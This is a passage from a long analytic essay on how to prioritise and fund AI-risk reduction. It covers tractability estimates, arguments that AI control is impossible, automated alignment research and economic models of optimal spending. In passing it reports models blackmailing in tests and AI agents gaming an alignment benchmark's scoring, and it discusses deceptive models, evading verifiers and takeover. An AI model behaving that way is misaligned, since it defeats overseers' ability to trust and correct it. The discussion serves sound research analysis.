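A hundredfold range is also wide enough to reverse many practical choices. Cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but gets about 100 times the research funding, according to Coefficient Giving. If the two are equally tractable, an extra dollar of tuberculosis research prevents about twelve times as many deaths as an extra dollar of cancer research. But if doubling the effort would solve 20% of cancer and 1% of tuberculosis, cancer research is the better choice. Both percentages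 are within Kwa's range.

In everyday speech, people usually call a problem tractable if a given amount of money would achieve a lot. Tractability in this sense is the share solved per doubling multiplied by neglectedness, and it can vary at least as widely as neglectedness does. The dam had a 500-fold advantage by this measure. So reading 3 is probably false for most problems if tractability means the share solved per doubling, but it could well be true if it means the share solved per dollar.

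### Is AI risk an exception?

Kwa allows for problems far outside the hundredfold range. Some may be impossible to solve, as teleportation would be if the laws of physics forbid it. For others, there may be no plan of attack. The mathematician Richard Hamming said that researchers at Bell Labs never worked on time travel or antigravity, however valuable a solution would be, because they had no way to begin. The volcano was like this before anyone proposed a line of research. For some problems, the returns to effort aren't logarithmic.

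People could prevent an AI catastrophe by not building the most dangerous systems, so the goal isn't impossible in the way that teleportation may be. A particular approach might still be impossible. For example, perhaps no training method can guarantee that a system far more capable than its developers will act as they intend.

People disagree more about whether there is a plan of attack. A comment on Kwa's post cites Rob Bensinger's summary of the view at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. The institute saw no promising angle of attack on the core of the problem. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) found far more optimism. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 experts rated areas of technical research from a list of 105 on importance and tractability. All but one rated at least one area four out of five or higher on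 both.

The survey is weaker evidence on this question than it looks. An area counted as tractable if $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements", which may not make a catastrophe less likely. It counted as important if solving it would significantly reduce the risk of harms that kill more than 100 people or cost more than $10 billion, a much lower threshold than catastrophe. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly people who had published in these areas, and researchers who thought their field was hopeless would probably have left it. Only about one in ten of those invited took part.

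Six of the ten most promising areas were about better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. An evaluation can reveal a danger, but people still have to act on it. Eight areas were rated important but not tractable at this scale, including work on understanding how models reason and on extracting the knowledge stored in them. These are closer to what the institute would call the core of the problem. So the two views may be compatible, since there are plans for measuring and monitoring AI systems but much less of a plan for ensuring that a highly capable one has the right goals.

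Extra money can also achieve little until total spending is large. When COVID-19 appeared, increasing spending on a vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay to supply billions of people. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference. Some work on AI security may be similar. The other areas that the experts thought intractable at $10 million involved protecting models and the hardware they run on, and O'Brien and colleagues expect these to need larger programmes lasting several years.

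*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* gives the example of a railway, where another 1% of progress is worth nothing if work stops before the line is finished. An alignment method that fails in the most capable systems might be equally useless against a takeover. Kwa's argument can still apply if nobody knows how much work is needed, because each doubling of effort adds to the chance of finishing, but it fails if the amount is known and far out of reach.

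Kwa's intuition about hard problems depends on imagining a thousandfold increase in resources, and there may not be time for that with AI. A field that spends $10 million could in principle grow to $10 billion. But if an AI takeover is only three years away, as Christiano fears it may be, spending would have to grow tenfold every year to reach that level in time. Even then, the field might not find enough people who could do the work.

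These points don't put AI risk as a whole outside the hundredfold range. Some parts, such as monitoring AI agents, look like ordinary research problems. For others, a 10% chance of success from the next doubling of effort may be far too optimistic. Using that figure for all of AI risk averages over work that differs greatly in tractability.

### Estimating the effect directly

The researcher John Halstead doubts that the three ratios are needed. Anyone who knows all three already knows how much good an extra dollar does, which is what a funder wants to find out. The amount already spent, R, cancels out of the formula. Where possible, Halstead would rather estimate the effect of the extra money directly, without measuring the whole problem or counting everyone who works on it. This also avoids assuming that returns diminish.

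One of Halstead's examples comes from the development economist Lant Pritchett, who compares a well-tested programme for very poor households with economic research. The programme produced about $1.70 of benefits for every dollar spent. Employing every economist in the world for fifty years might have cost $300 billion, and China's change of economic strategy produced about $14 trillion of extra output. If the economists' work raised the probability of that change by just 4 percentage points, it was worth $560 billion, or nearly $1.90 per dollar. Pritchett could make this comparison without knowing the total size of world poverty or how neglected economics was.

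But the calculation depends on the 4-point figure, and the evidence for such figures is usually poor. 80,000 Hours defends the framework by arguing that direct estimates are extremely hard for political advocacy, original research, and fields with no known well-studied intervention. Work on AI risk often involves all three. Most people would struggle to say what $1,000 of alignment research achieves, but might find it a little easier to guess the effect of doubling the field.

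Halstead accepts that the framework can help when direct estimates aren't feasible. It seems best suited to narrowing down a long list of problems. Once a funder has a particular proposal, such as a new test for deception or a law on reporting accidents, scores for AI risk in general are little help in judging whether it would work. Halstead thinks high-stakes decisions require a detailed look at questions such as whether technical safety research can make progress.

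### What counts as the problem

The framework's results also depend on where people draw the boundaries of a problem. Lizka Vaintrob finds it useful for comparing fairly narrow problems of a similar kind, such as malaria and diabetes, but has described several ways it misleads people about broader ones.

People may create an illusion of tractability by applying a figure such as 10% per doubling of effort to a whole problem when the work they have in mind could only solve part of it. Vaintrob doubts, for instance, that any amount of technical alignment research could reduce the risk of AI systems making the Earth uninhabitable to about zero. If alignment research can address at most 40% of the risk of AI catastrophe, a doubling of effort that solves 10% of that part removes 4% of the total risk.

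The hundredfold range can make this worse. Suppose a charity plans to vaccinate 100 people, then redefines the problem to include another 100,000 whom it can't reach because they live in a war zone. The problem is now about 1,000 times larger, but the charity will still vaccinate only the original 100, so the problem's tractability should fall by a factor of 1,000. Someone who believes that tractability never varies by more than a factor of 100 will reduce it by 100 at most, and the same project will look ten times better than before. An AI safety group could unintentionally enlarge its problem in the same way by describing its goal as a good long-term future for humanity.

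Another mistake is to define a problem broadly when measuring its size but narrowly when measuring the effort going into it. This is easy to do with AI risk. Estimates of its size usually include misuse, loss of control, and perhaps wars that AI makes more likely. Counts of the people working on it may include only those at organisations with "AI safety" in their descriptions, leaving out company security teams, biosecurity agencies and diplomats.

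Suppose, for illustration, that the total risk is 10% and that all the relevant work costs $4 billion a year. Technical alignment research accounts for $200 million of that and addresses 2 percentage points of the risk. Assume that doubling the effort on a problem solves 10% of it, however someone defines the problem, and that smaller increases have proportional effects.

| How the problem is defined | Size of the risk | Current spending | Risk removed by an extra $1 million |
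|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly throughout | 10 points | $4 billion | 0.00025 points |
| Narrowly throughout | 2 points | $200 million | 0.001 points |
| Broad size, narrow effort | 10 points | $200 million | 0.005 points |

The inconsistent definition makes the money look 20 times as effective as the broad definition does, and five times as effective as the narrow one does. The broad and narrow definitions are both consistent, but the narrow one gives a figure four times as high because alignment research gets less money for its share of the risk than the other work does. The narrow figure is the relevant one for a donor who plans to fund alignment research.

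80,000 Hours warns that defining the problem differently for scale and for neglectedness will distort the result. Yet it usually counts only direct effort, meaning work by people deliberately trying to solve the problem. This leaves out work such as the general biomedical research that probably produces much of the progress against ageing. 80,000 Hours compensates by lowering the solvability score, because doubling a small part of the total effort solves less of the problem. In the example, alignment research is a twentieth of all relevant spending, so if it is no more effective than the rest, doubling it would remove about 0.5% of the total risk instead of 10%. That is a twentieth of Kwa's baseline, so anyone who assumes that tractability is always within a factor of ten of the baseline won't lower the score enough.

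## Working on a problem of unknown difficulty

Kwa's baseline of a 10% chance per doubling is a guess for problems of unknown difficulty. The reasoning behind such guesses comes largely from a model in Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, published by the Global Priorities Project in 2014. Some tasks are hard but predictable. Giving every child a laptop would be expensive, but people could roughly estimate the cost. With nuclear fusion or an unproved mathematical conjecture, they may not know the resources needed even to within a factor of ten.

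In the model, each problem has a difficulty, D. People solve the problem completely once they have spent D units of resources on it, with no partial solution before then. Nobody knows D in advance. As a rough test of this kind of ignorance, Cotton-Barratt suggests that no tenfold range, such as 10 to 100 units, should have more than a 30% chance of containing D.

Let x be the least that a solution could plausibly take and y the most. The simplest assumption is that D is equally likely to fall within any doubling between them. The chance of success by the time people have spent z units is then the share of the distance from x to y that they have covered, measured on a logarithmic scale:

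log(z/x) / log(y/x)

The slope of this curve is 1/(z × ln(y/x)), where ln is the natural logarithm. It gives the chance, judged before any work begins, that success will come at the next unit after z. People who have already spent z units and failed know something more, which is that D is greater than z. The remaining range runs from z to y, so z takes the place of x, and the chance that the next unit succeeds is:

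1 / (z × ln(y/z))

Suppose a problem could take anywhere from 1 to 10,000 units of work, and researchers have done 100 without success. On a logarithmic scale they are halfway, so they had an even chance of solving it by now. The next unit has a 1/(100 × 4.6) chance of success, or about 0.2%. Doubling the total to 200 units would give them a ln(2)/ln(100) chance, or about 15%.

Cotton-Barratt compares this with a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. After z units without success, the chance that the next unit succeeds is α/z, where the constant α is larger for easier problems. At α = 0.22, the next unit has the same chance as in the example, and a doubling has a 14% chance instead of 15%. The gap widens with more failures. After 1,000 units without success, a doubling still has a 14% chance under the Pareto distribution but a 30% chance under the earlier one, because researchers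 who are sure that 10,000 units would be enough must think they are getting close.

Both versions assume that a solution exists. Someone who was only 70% sure of this at the start should be less sure after 100 failed units. The chance of failing this long was 50% if a solution exists and 100% if none does, so the total probability of failure was (70% × 50%) + (30% × 100%) = 65%. The probability that a solution exists is now 35/65, or about 54%. This lowers the chance that a doubling succeeds from 15% to 8%.

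### Alignment research

Applying the model to alignment requires guesses for z and y. A commenter on Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* (2022) put z at about 100,000 hours by imagining 20 researchers working 20 hours a week for five years. That leaves out background study, and the field has grown since. If a solution exists and could take up to 10 million hours, doubling the 100,000 hours has a 15% chance of finding it. If it could take up to a billion hours, the chance is 7.5%, so a hundredfold error in y only halves the answer, as with fusion.

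The assumption that progress comes all at once fits some of this work badly. Cotton-Barratt also considered fields with many separate problems, whose difficulties vary widely and are mostly unrelated to their benefits. In such a field, each doubling of effort should produce about as much benefit as the last, so people would see steady progress instead of waiting for one success. The exception is a field where a single discovery matters far more than the rest.

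Alignment may be that exception. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, describes rapid progress on current models. Simple changes to training data nearly eliminated one kind of misbehaviour, which had included blackmail in tests. But Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Leike considers the hard part, overseeing systems that people can't understand, to be unsolved.

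Leike hopes to avoid working on the hard part directly by first building an AI system that is about as good as human researchers at alignment research, and trustworthy enough to do it. If people could eventually have worked out how to align a superintelligence, this system could too. Building this system may have a much lower D than the whole problem, though the plan still depends on a solution existing.

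### Is control impossible?

Roman Yampolskiy thinks there isn't one. Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in it, and Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, could find no proof that anyone can control a system much more capable than its makers. Yampolskiy then argues that nobody can have complete control and complete safety together, using four ways in which a self-driving car might respond to "Please stop the car!":

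- Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for orders, and stops at a gym because the passenger could use the exercise.

Explicit control fails on the order "Disobey!", which a system can neither obey nor disobey without contradiction. Delegated control leaves the machine in charge. The other two types trade some control for some safety and guarantee neither. Yampolskiy concludes that people can hope for "Safer AI" at best, and that this isn't good enough when extinction is possible.

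The paradox shows that no system can carry out every possible order. That is a weak result, since a useful system could refuse contradictory orders. The trade-off between control and safety is more serious, but it rules out only a perfect combination of the two.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) makes a stricter argument from the theory of computation. It shows that no program can decide, for every possible AI model, whether all its outputs will be acceptable. If such a verifier existed, someone could write a model that ran the verifier on its own code, then misbehaved if the verifier approved it and behaved well if not, so the verdict would be wrong either way.

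This result concerns arbitrary models, and developers can choose which ones to build. Melo and colleagues propose building them only from parts with proven properties. In one of their designs, a second program checks each output and replaces any that it rejects with a harmless default. This guarantees that the system never releases a rejected output, but someone still has to write a program that recognises harm. An agent that acts in a long series of steps may also cause harm that a guarantee about single outputs doesn't rule out.

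Yampolskiy quotes several people who are less pessimistic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, warns against confusing a mathematical proof of impossibility with "I can't see any way to do that". A claim that nobody can do something covers every method anyone will ever think of, so a single working method would refute it. Paul Christiano argues that early failures are weak evidence that a problem is hard. The model roughly supports this, since researchers who failed across half of the plausible range, measured in doublings, should lower their belief in a solution only from 70% to 54%.

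A funder most needs to know whether imperfect control is worth anything. A method that reduced the chance of everyone dying from 10% to 5% would save 400 million lives on average. Yampolskiy, however, writes that for existential risks "there is no such thing as partial safety". The best argument for his view is in *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, a Scientific American article by the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt. Hunt expects a superintelligence to find any hole in its constraints, however small, so an imperfect method would fail every time. If so, no imperfect method could reduce the risk to 5%. But this is a prediction about how such systems will behave, and none of the impossibility proofs establishes it.

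Yampolskiy and Hunt also disagree about how much safety work could help. Yampolskiy told Hunt that it might raise the chance of aligned, controllable AI from 1% to 2%. Hunt thought a rise from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely. If AI would otherwise kill all 8 billion people, Yampolskiy's increase would save 80 million lives on average, while Hunt's would save less than a hundredth of a life. Yampolskiy's estimate would therefore justify a great deal of research, even though he is the leading advocate of the view that controlling AI is impossible.

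The model shows how much the initial belief matters. These figures are for the same example, after 100 units without success:

| Initial belief that a solution exists | Belief after the failures | Chance that a doubling succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 15% |
| 70% | 54% | 8% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.08% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 2 trillion | 1 in 13 trillion |

Hunt also objects that safety research encourages companies to keep building more powerful systems, in the belief that somebody will have a solution in time. This could cancel the research's benefit. On Yampolskiy's figures, a superintelligence would have a 99% chance of causing disaster without the research and a 98% chance with it. If there is a 50% chance that someone builds one, the total risk without the research is 49.5%. If the research encourages companies enough to raise that chance to 51%, the total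 risk rises to about 50%. An even smaller increase would make the research harmful if it did less to make a superintelligence safe.

### Paying to look for a remedy

As the volcano example showed, research can be worth funding before anyone knows how to reduce a risk. The condition is that the chance of finding a remedy, times what the remedy would be worth, exceeds the cost of the search:

q × V > C

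V is the expected harm that the remedy would prevent, minus the cost of using it. A remedy that nobody could afford to use would add nothing. With a limited budget, the search must also do better than other uses of the money.

Suppose again that avoiding an AI catastrophe is worth $1,000 trillion, so that a remedy that removed one percentage point of risk would be worth $10 trillion. If each unit of research costs $10 million, doubling the effort from 100 to 200 units costs $1 billion. For someone who started out 70% sure that a solution exists, the doubling is worth about $800 billion. For someone who started at 1%, it is worth about $7.6 billion, still well above its cost, but for someone who started at one in a trillion, it is worth 75 cents.

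A search may also be useful if it shows that there is no remedy. Christiano points out that a proof that alignment is impossible would help, because nobody wants to build an unaligned system and countries could more easily agree not to build one. The benefit of the search is then q × V plus the chance of such a proof times the value of having it. Perhaps the search should appeal even to people who share Yampolskiy's view, since a convincing proof would strengthen their case for stopping.

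Researchers should stop when the next unit costs more than its chance of success times V. Suppose a more modest remedy is worth $50 billion, and the funder initially thinks it 70% likely that a solution exists. After 100 units without success, the next one has a 0.12% chance of success and is worth about $58 million, nearly six times its cost. Both figures fall as the search continues. After about 770 units, or $7.7 billion of spending, the next unit is worth only the $10 million it costs. The funder should then stop, even though it should still think it 39% likely that a solution exists, because further work is no longer worth its cost. For the $10 trillion remedy, the search would be worth continuing to 10,000 units.

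A funder can also wait. Cotton-Barratt compares spending a dollar on research now with investing it and spending it a year later. Suppose the next unit of spending has a k/z chance of solving the problem, where z is total spending so far, a solution would bring benefits of B a year, and the interest rate is i. The funder should then pause research when total spending reaches kB/i. With 3% interest and k at 1/15, that is about twice one year's benefits. But the rule assumes that delay only postpones the benefits. If an AI takeover might come first, research that finishes too late is worth nothing, so waiting risks losing much more than a year's benefits.

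Researchers may also stop because they think they have found enough. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because current strategies seemed sufficient and there was "no point" in more speculative work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut an estimate of the chance of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. That estimate leaves less risk for new research to remove, but an extinction risk of up to 8% would still justify a large search.

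### When AI does the research

In 2022, Kwa used the Riemann hypothesis as one example of a really difficult problem. It is a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function closely connected with the prime numbers. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how an unreleased version of Claude attempted the problem and failed, but made progress on a related question. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that on 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude.

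The failure in August was a poor guide to what would happen in November. In the model, a failed attempt shows only that D is greater than the effort so far. When effort grows slowly, the next doubling may take decades, so a long record of failure is good evidence that the problem will not be solved soon. That record is much weaker evidence if AI systems multiply the available effort within months.

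In Anthropic's experiment on alignment, an hour of AI research cost $22. If an AI hour were worth as much as a human one, 100,000 hours would cost $2.2 million. But when labour gets cheaper, the chance of success rises by a smaller factor than the price falls. In the 70% example, paying for another 100 units has an 8% chance of success. If the price per unit falls to a tenth, the same money buys 1,000 units, and the chance rises to 28%. This is only 3.5 times as high because each further doubling takes twice as many units as the last.

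Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* gave mixed evidence about whether AI can do alignment research. It tested ways for a weak model to teach a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman system. A score of 0 meant that the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant that it reached its own full ability. Two human researchers scored 0.23 after seven days. Nine copies of Claude scored 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026) reports that the agents also found ways to game the scoring, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain vanished on a production model.

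AI agents have also done well at repairing known faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents retrained models to reduce problems such as deception and flattery, and existing benchmarks measured the results. Their best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. The comparison favoured the agents, because each researcher had at most eight hours and submitted a single idea, which they could not refine against the benchmarks.

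Mathematicians could trust the Riemann proof without understanding it. It consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Lean proof within a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Volunteers confirmed that the code proved the right statement and ran it through several independent checkers. The checkers themselves had needed improvement. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls writing a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false result, because AI systems had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers.

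Safety research has nothing comparable for its most important question, whether a very capable system will behave well when it has the chance to misbehave. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI systems doing safety research could convince people that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone. Some of the necessary judgements have no clear standard of success, and people tend to get them wrong in systematic ways. A commenter on Leike's post argues that human scientists catch one another's errors partly because they make different ones, whereas copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

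More labour can't compensate for a weak test. Suppose AI agents propose 1,000 alignment methods, of which one works, and a test passes that one along with 1% of the others. About 11 methods pass, so a developer who picks one of them has a 9% chance of getting the one that works. If the agents propose ten times as many methods of the same quality, about 110 pass, ten of which work, and the chance is still 9%. The extra labour would help if the agents used it to improve the test. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is fairly hopeful about this, arguing that AI systems could do a great deal of experimental work, which people know how to evaluate, and that the results would help with the more conceptual work.

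AI labour also speeds up the work that creates the danger. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* argues that the important question is whether alignment research speeds up as much as research on making AI more capable. Researchers can test whether a new model is better at programming by giving it a program to write, but testing a doubtful safety method on a dangerous system could cause the disaster the method was meant to prevent. If dangerous systems are ten years away at the present pace, and AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast but safety research only twice as fast, those systems will arrive in one year, and safety researchers will have done two years' worth of work instead of ten.

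## How much of its income a society should spend on reducing AI risk

Unlike a funder with a fixed budget, a government has to decide how much to spend as well as where to spend it. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, works out an answer for AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year, as people cut back their activity to avoid a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

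Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right response to Covid. A better argument uses the value US agencies place on saving a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year. But that is the value of removing the risk completely, so Jones builds a model to adjust for how much of the risk the money would remove.

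### The basic condition

In the model, people give up some of their consumption for a period of T years. At the end of it, the catastrophe either kills everyone or never happens. If s is the share of income that people spend on prevention, the best share satisfies:

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here δ is the risk, η is the elasticity of risk (the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%), and v is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. The condition restates the general rule for spending on prevention. It includes δ only because η measures a relative change in risk, which δ converts into percentage points.

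Jones first tries some rough, deliberately low numbers. An average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a risk of 1% and an elasticity of 0.01, the right-hand side is:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

If the elasticity is 0.01, society should spend about 1.8% of GDP on reducing AI risk. Jones considers an elasticity at least that high plausible but offers no evidence for it. If it were 0.001, the figure would be 0.18%.

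### How spending lowers the risk

The full model replaces the fixed elasticity with a formula for the risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

The risk without any spending is δ₀. Spending can remove a share φ of it, and the rest, (1 − φ)δ₀, remains whatever anyone does. N is the number of people, x is what each of them spends, and α determines how quickly the removable part shrinks as spending rises. The curve has the same shape as the one for the chemical plant.

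Since α is hard to interpret, Jones sets it from ξ, the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate, through the formula αN = −T × ln(1 − ξ). In the baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, ξ is also one half, and the period T is ten years. Spending one year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%.

On these assumptions the best share is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or about 1.6 years' GDP in total. That would remove two thirds of the removable risk. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

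| Assumption changed | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable (φ = 0.2) | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk is removable (φ = 0.8) | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| Less effective spending (ξ = 0.2) | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| More effective spending (ξ = 0.8) | 12.5 | 0.57% |
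| Five years until the risk arrives | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Twenty years until the risk arrives | 10.2 | 0.62% |

None of these figures includes any value for future generations. If people cared about a future population as large as today's and valued each of its lives at twice the remaining life of an average American, the baseline would rise to 29.5%.

Most of the increase from 1.8% to 15.8% comes from spending being more effective at reducing risk. At the best level of spending in the baseline, the elasticity is 0.275, more than 27 times the value in the rough estimate, while the risk is somewhat below 1%.

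The model treats the removable share and the size of the risk in exactly the same way. The best spending solves:

e^(αNx) = αN × φδ₀ × βV/u′(c)

The last term is the discounted value of future life in units of present consumption. φ and δ₀ appear only as a product, which is the removable risk in percentage points. Halving the removable share to 25% therefore has the same effect on spending as halving the risk to 0.5%. In both cases, optimal spending is 8.3% of GDP and lowers the risk by 0.11 percentage points. The remaining risk is higher when the removable share is halved, at 0.89% instead of 0.39%.

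Someone who thinks the risk is 50%, but that only a hundredth of it can be removed, should spend the same 15.8% of income as someone who thinks the risk is 1% and half of it can be removed. The dead-anyway effect doesn't arise here, because people give up the money before the catastrophe could happen and so feel the loss whether or not it does.

As effectiveness (ξ) increases, by contrast, the best share of income to spend first rises and then falls. Raising ξ from 0.2 to 0.5 more than doubles the best share, but raising it to 0.8 lowers the share to 12.5%, and at 0.99 it is only about 7%. When a remedy is weak, each dollar reduces risk too little to justify spending much. When it is very strong, a smaller sum removes most of the risk that can be removed. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending peaks at about 15.9% of income when ξ is about 0.47, so Jones's baseline value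 of 0.5 gives almost the highest spending possible.

### When the best amount is nothing

The first dollar is the most effective one in this model, so if it isn't worth spending, none is. Setting x to zero in the formula above makes the left side equal to 1. The best amount is therefore zero when the right side is less than 1. Since αN is roughly ξT when ξ is small, Jones simplifies this to:

ξ × T × WTP < 1

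WTP, or willingness to pay, is the most it is worth paying to remove all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. After ten years, an average 40-year-old has 30 years left to live instead of 40. With discounting, the rest of their life is then worth about 120 years of consumption, so removing half of a 1% risk of losing it is worth 0.6 years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If φ or ξ were five times smaller, the result would be 0.6, which is below 1, and society should spend nothing. It should also spend nothing if the risk were ten times smaller.

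Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each uncertain quantity at random from a range in which every value was equally likely. The risk varied between 0% and 2%, the removable share between 0% and 100%, ξ between 0 and 0.99, the value of a life between $5 million and $15 million, and the period between five and 20 years. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, but the best level was still zero in 12.8% of the runs.

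### Ten years of costs

These results appear too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would lower each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life, or about a quarter of the cost.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The formulas compare the value of life, expressed in years of consumption, with spending that continues for ten years. A life worth 180 years of consumption is worth only 18 ten-year periods of consumption. With this correction, T drops out of the condition for spending nothing, which becomes ξ × WTP < 1. The baseline value of ξ × WTP is 0.3, so the best amount to spend is zero. A simpler calculation also supports spending nothing, because spending a year's GDP would cost each person $85,000 and lower the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which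 is worth $25,000 to them.

With the correction, a risk must be ten times as large to justify the same spending in the baseline, and the result of the rough calculation falls from 1.8% of GDP to 0.18%. If half the risk is removable, society should then spend 15.8% of GDP on a 10% risk, or 8.3% on a 5% risk. Risks of 5% and 10% aren't extreme estimates for AI. They were the median answers, depending on the question, in the survey of more than 2,500 researchers that Jones cites, though those answers weren't specifically for the next ten years.

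In slides from August 2025, Jones repeated the original results but concluded more modestly that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion, was "straightforward" to justify. In January 2026, Jones told Gilson (2026) that the best figure was at least 1% of US GDP, more than $310 billion a year, and that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

### Current spending

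The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from summer 2026, reports that the main philanthropic funders of AI safety gave roughly $550 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure includes $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. Many of the numbers are best guesses, and the total counts some grants twice because funders give to each other. It also leaves out spending by AI companies and governments.

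That $1.8 billion is about 0.006% of US GDP. Jones's 1% would be about 170 times as much, and even 0.18% would be about 30 times as much. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent $496.7 billion on data centres and other capital in the first nine months of 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*, though not all of it was for AI. At their third-quarter pace, the four companies spend 1% of US GDP in less than five months.

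*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports an estimate that the rising value of leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended charitable giving. Most of it may go to causes other than AI safety, such as global health and animal welfare. Even if all of it went to AI safety, it would be only about 0.12% of US GDP.

Jones describes AI companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Each company expects its competitors to carry on if it slows down, and may think it is safer than they are. Jones suggests a government could tax GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, and spend the revenue on safety research. Governments and researchers would still need to find effective ways to spend the money.

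### Where the effectiveness figures come from

Jones chose the values of φ and ξ without data on AI safety spending or its results. Tests on AI systems provide some evidence about particular methods, but nobody has measured what spending a year's GDP on AI safety would achieve.

The simulations don't solve this problem, because their result depends on how likely each value of φ is assumed to be. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, less than a tenth of the risk is removable in only 10% of the runs. Someone who doesn't know even φ's order of magnitude might instead give equal weight to each tenfold range between 0.001 and 1, much as Cotton-Barratt did for problems of unknown difficulty. Less than a tenth of the risk would then be removable in two thirds of the runs, and spending nothing would be best much more often.

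None of the runs includes spending that makes AI more dangerous, either. A commenter on the EA Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (more than a thousandfold) asks how much risk reduction its author assumed per dollar, and points out that many people working to reduce AI risk accuse others in the field of having increased it.

The shape of the curve relating spending to risk may matter even more than φ and ξ. Because Jones defines effectiveness in terms of a full year's GDP, the first few billion dollars barely reduce the risk in the baseline. Another $1.8 billion a year for ten years, doubling what philanthropists now give, would lower a 1% risk by only 0.0002 percentage points. If each doubling removed a tenth of the risk, as in Kwa's guess for a typical problem, the same money would lower it by 0.1 percentage points, 500 times as much.

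With returns like these, and with the ten years of costs counted in full, the best amount to spend on a 1% risk would be about 0.9% of GDP. That is close to Jones's 1%, even though the corrected baseline gave zero for a risk of the same size. But this result requires each doubling of spending to work as well as the last through about seven doublings, from $1.8 billion a year to more than $250 billion. The field would probably run out of researchers and good projects well before that.

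A society could also give up some uses of computing power to reduce AI risk. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among safety research, research on more capable systems, and its customers. In the baseline, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Cutting capability research as well lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point. These reductions are much larger than any in Jones's baseline, but they come from a calibrated simulation, and Gan, like Jones, has to assume how well safety research works.

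### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

A government doesn't need to know the ideal budget to decide whether a particular programme is worth its cost. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the method that US agencies use for road safety and pollution. Their chapter appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a book about the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, but they argue that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on that view.

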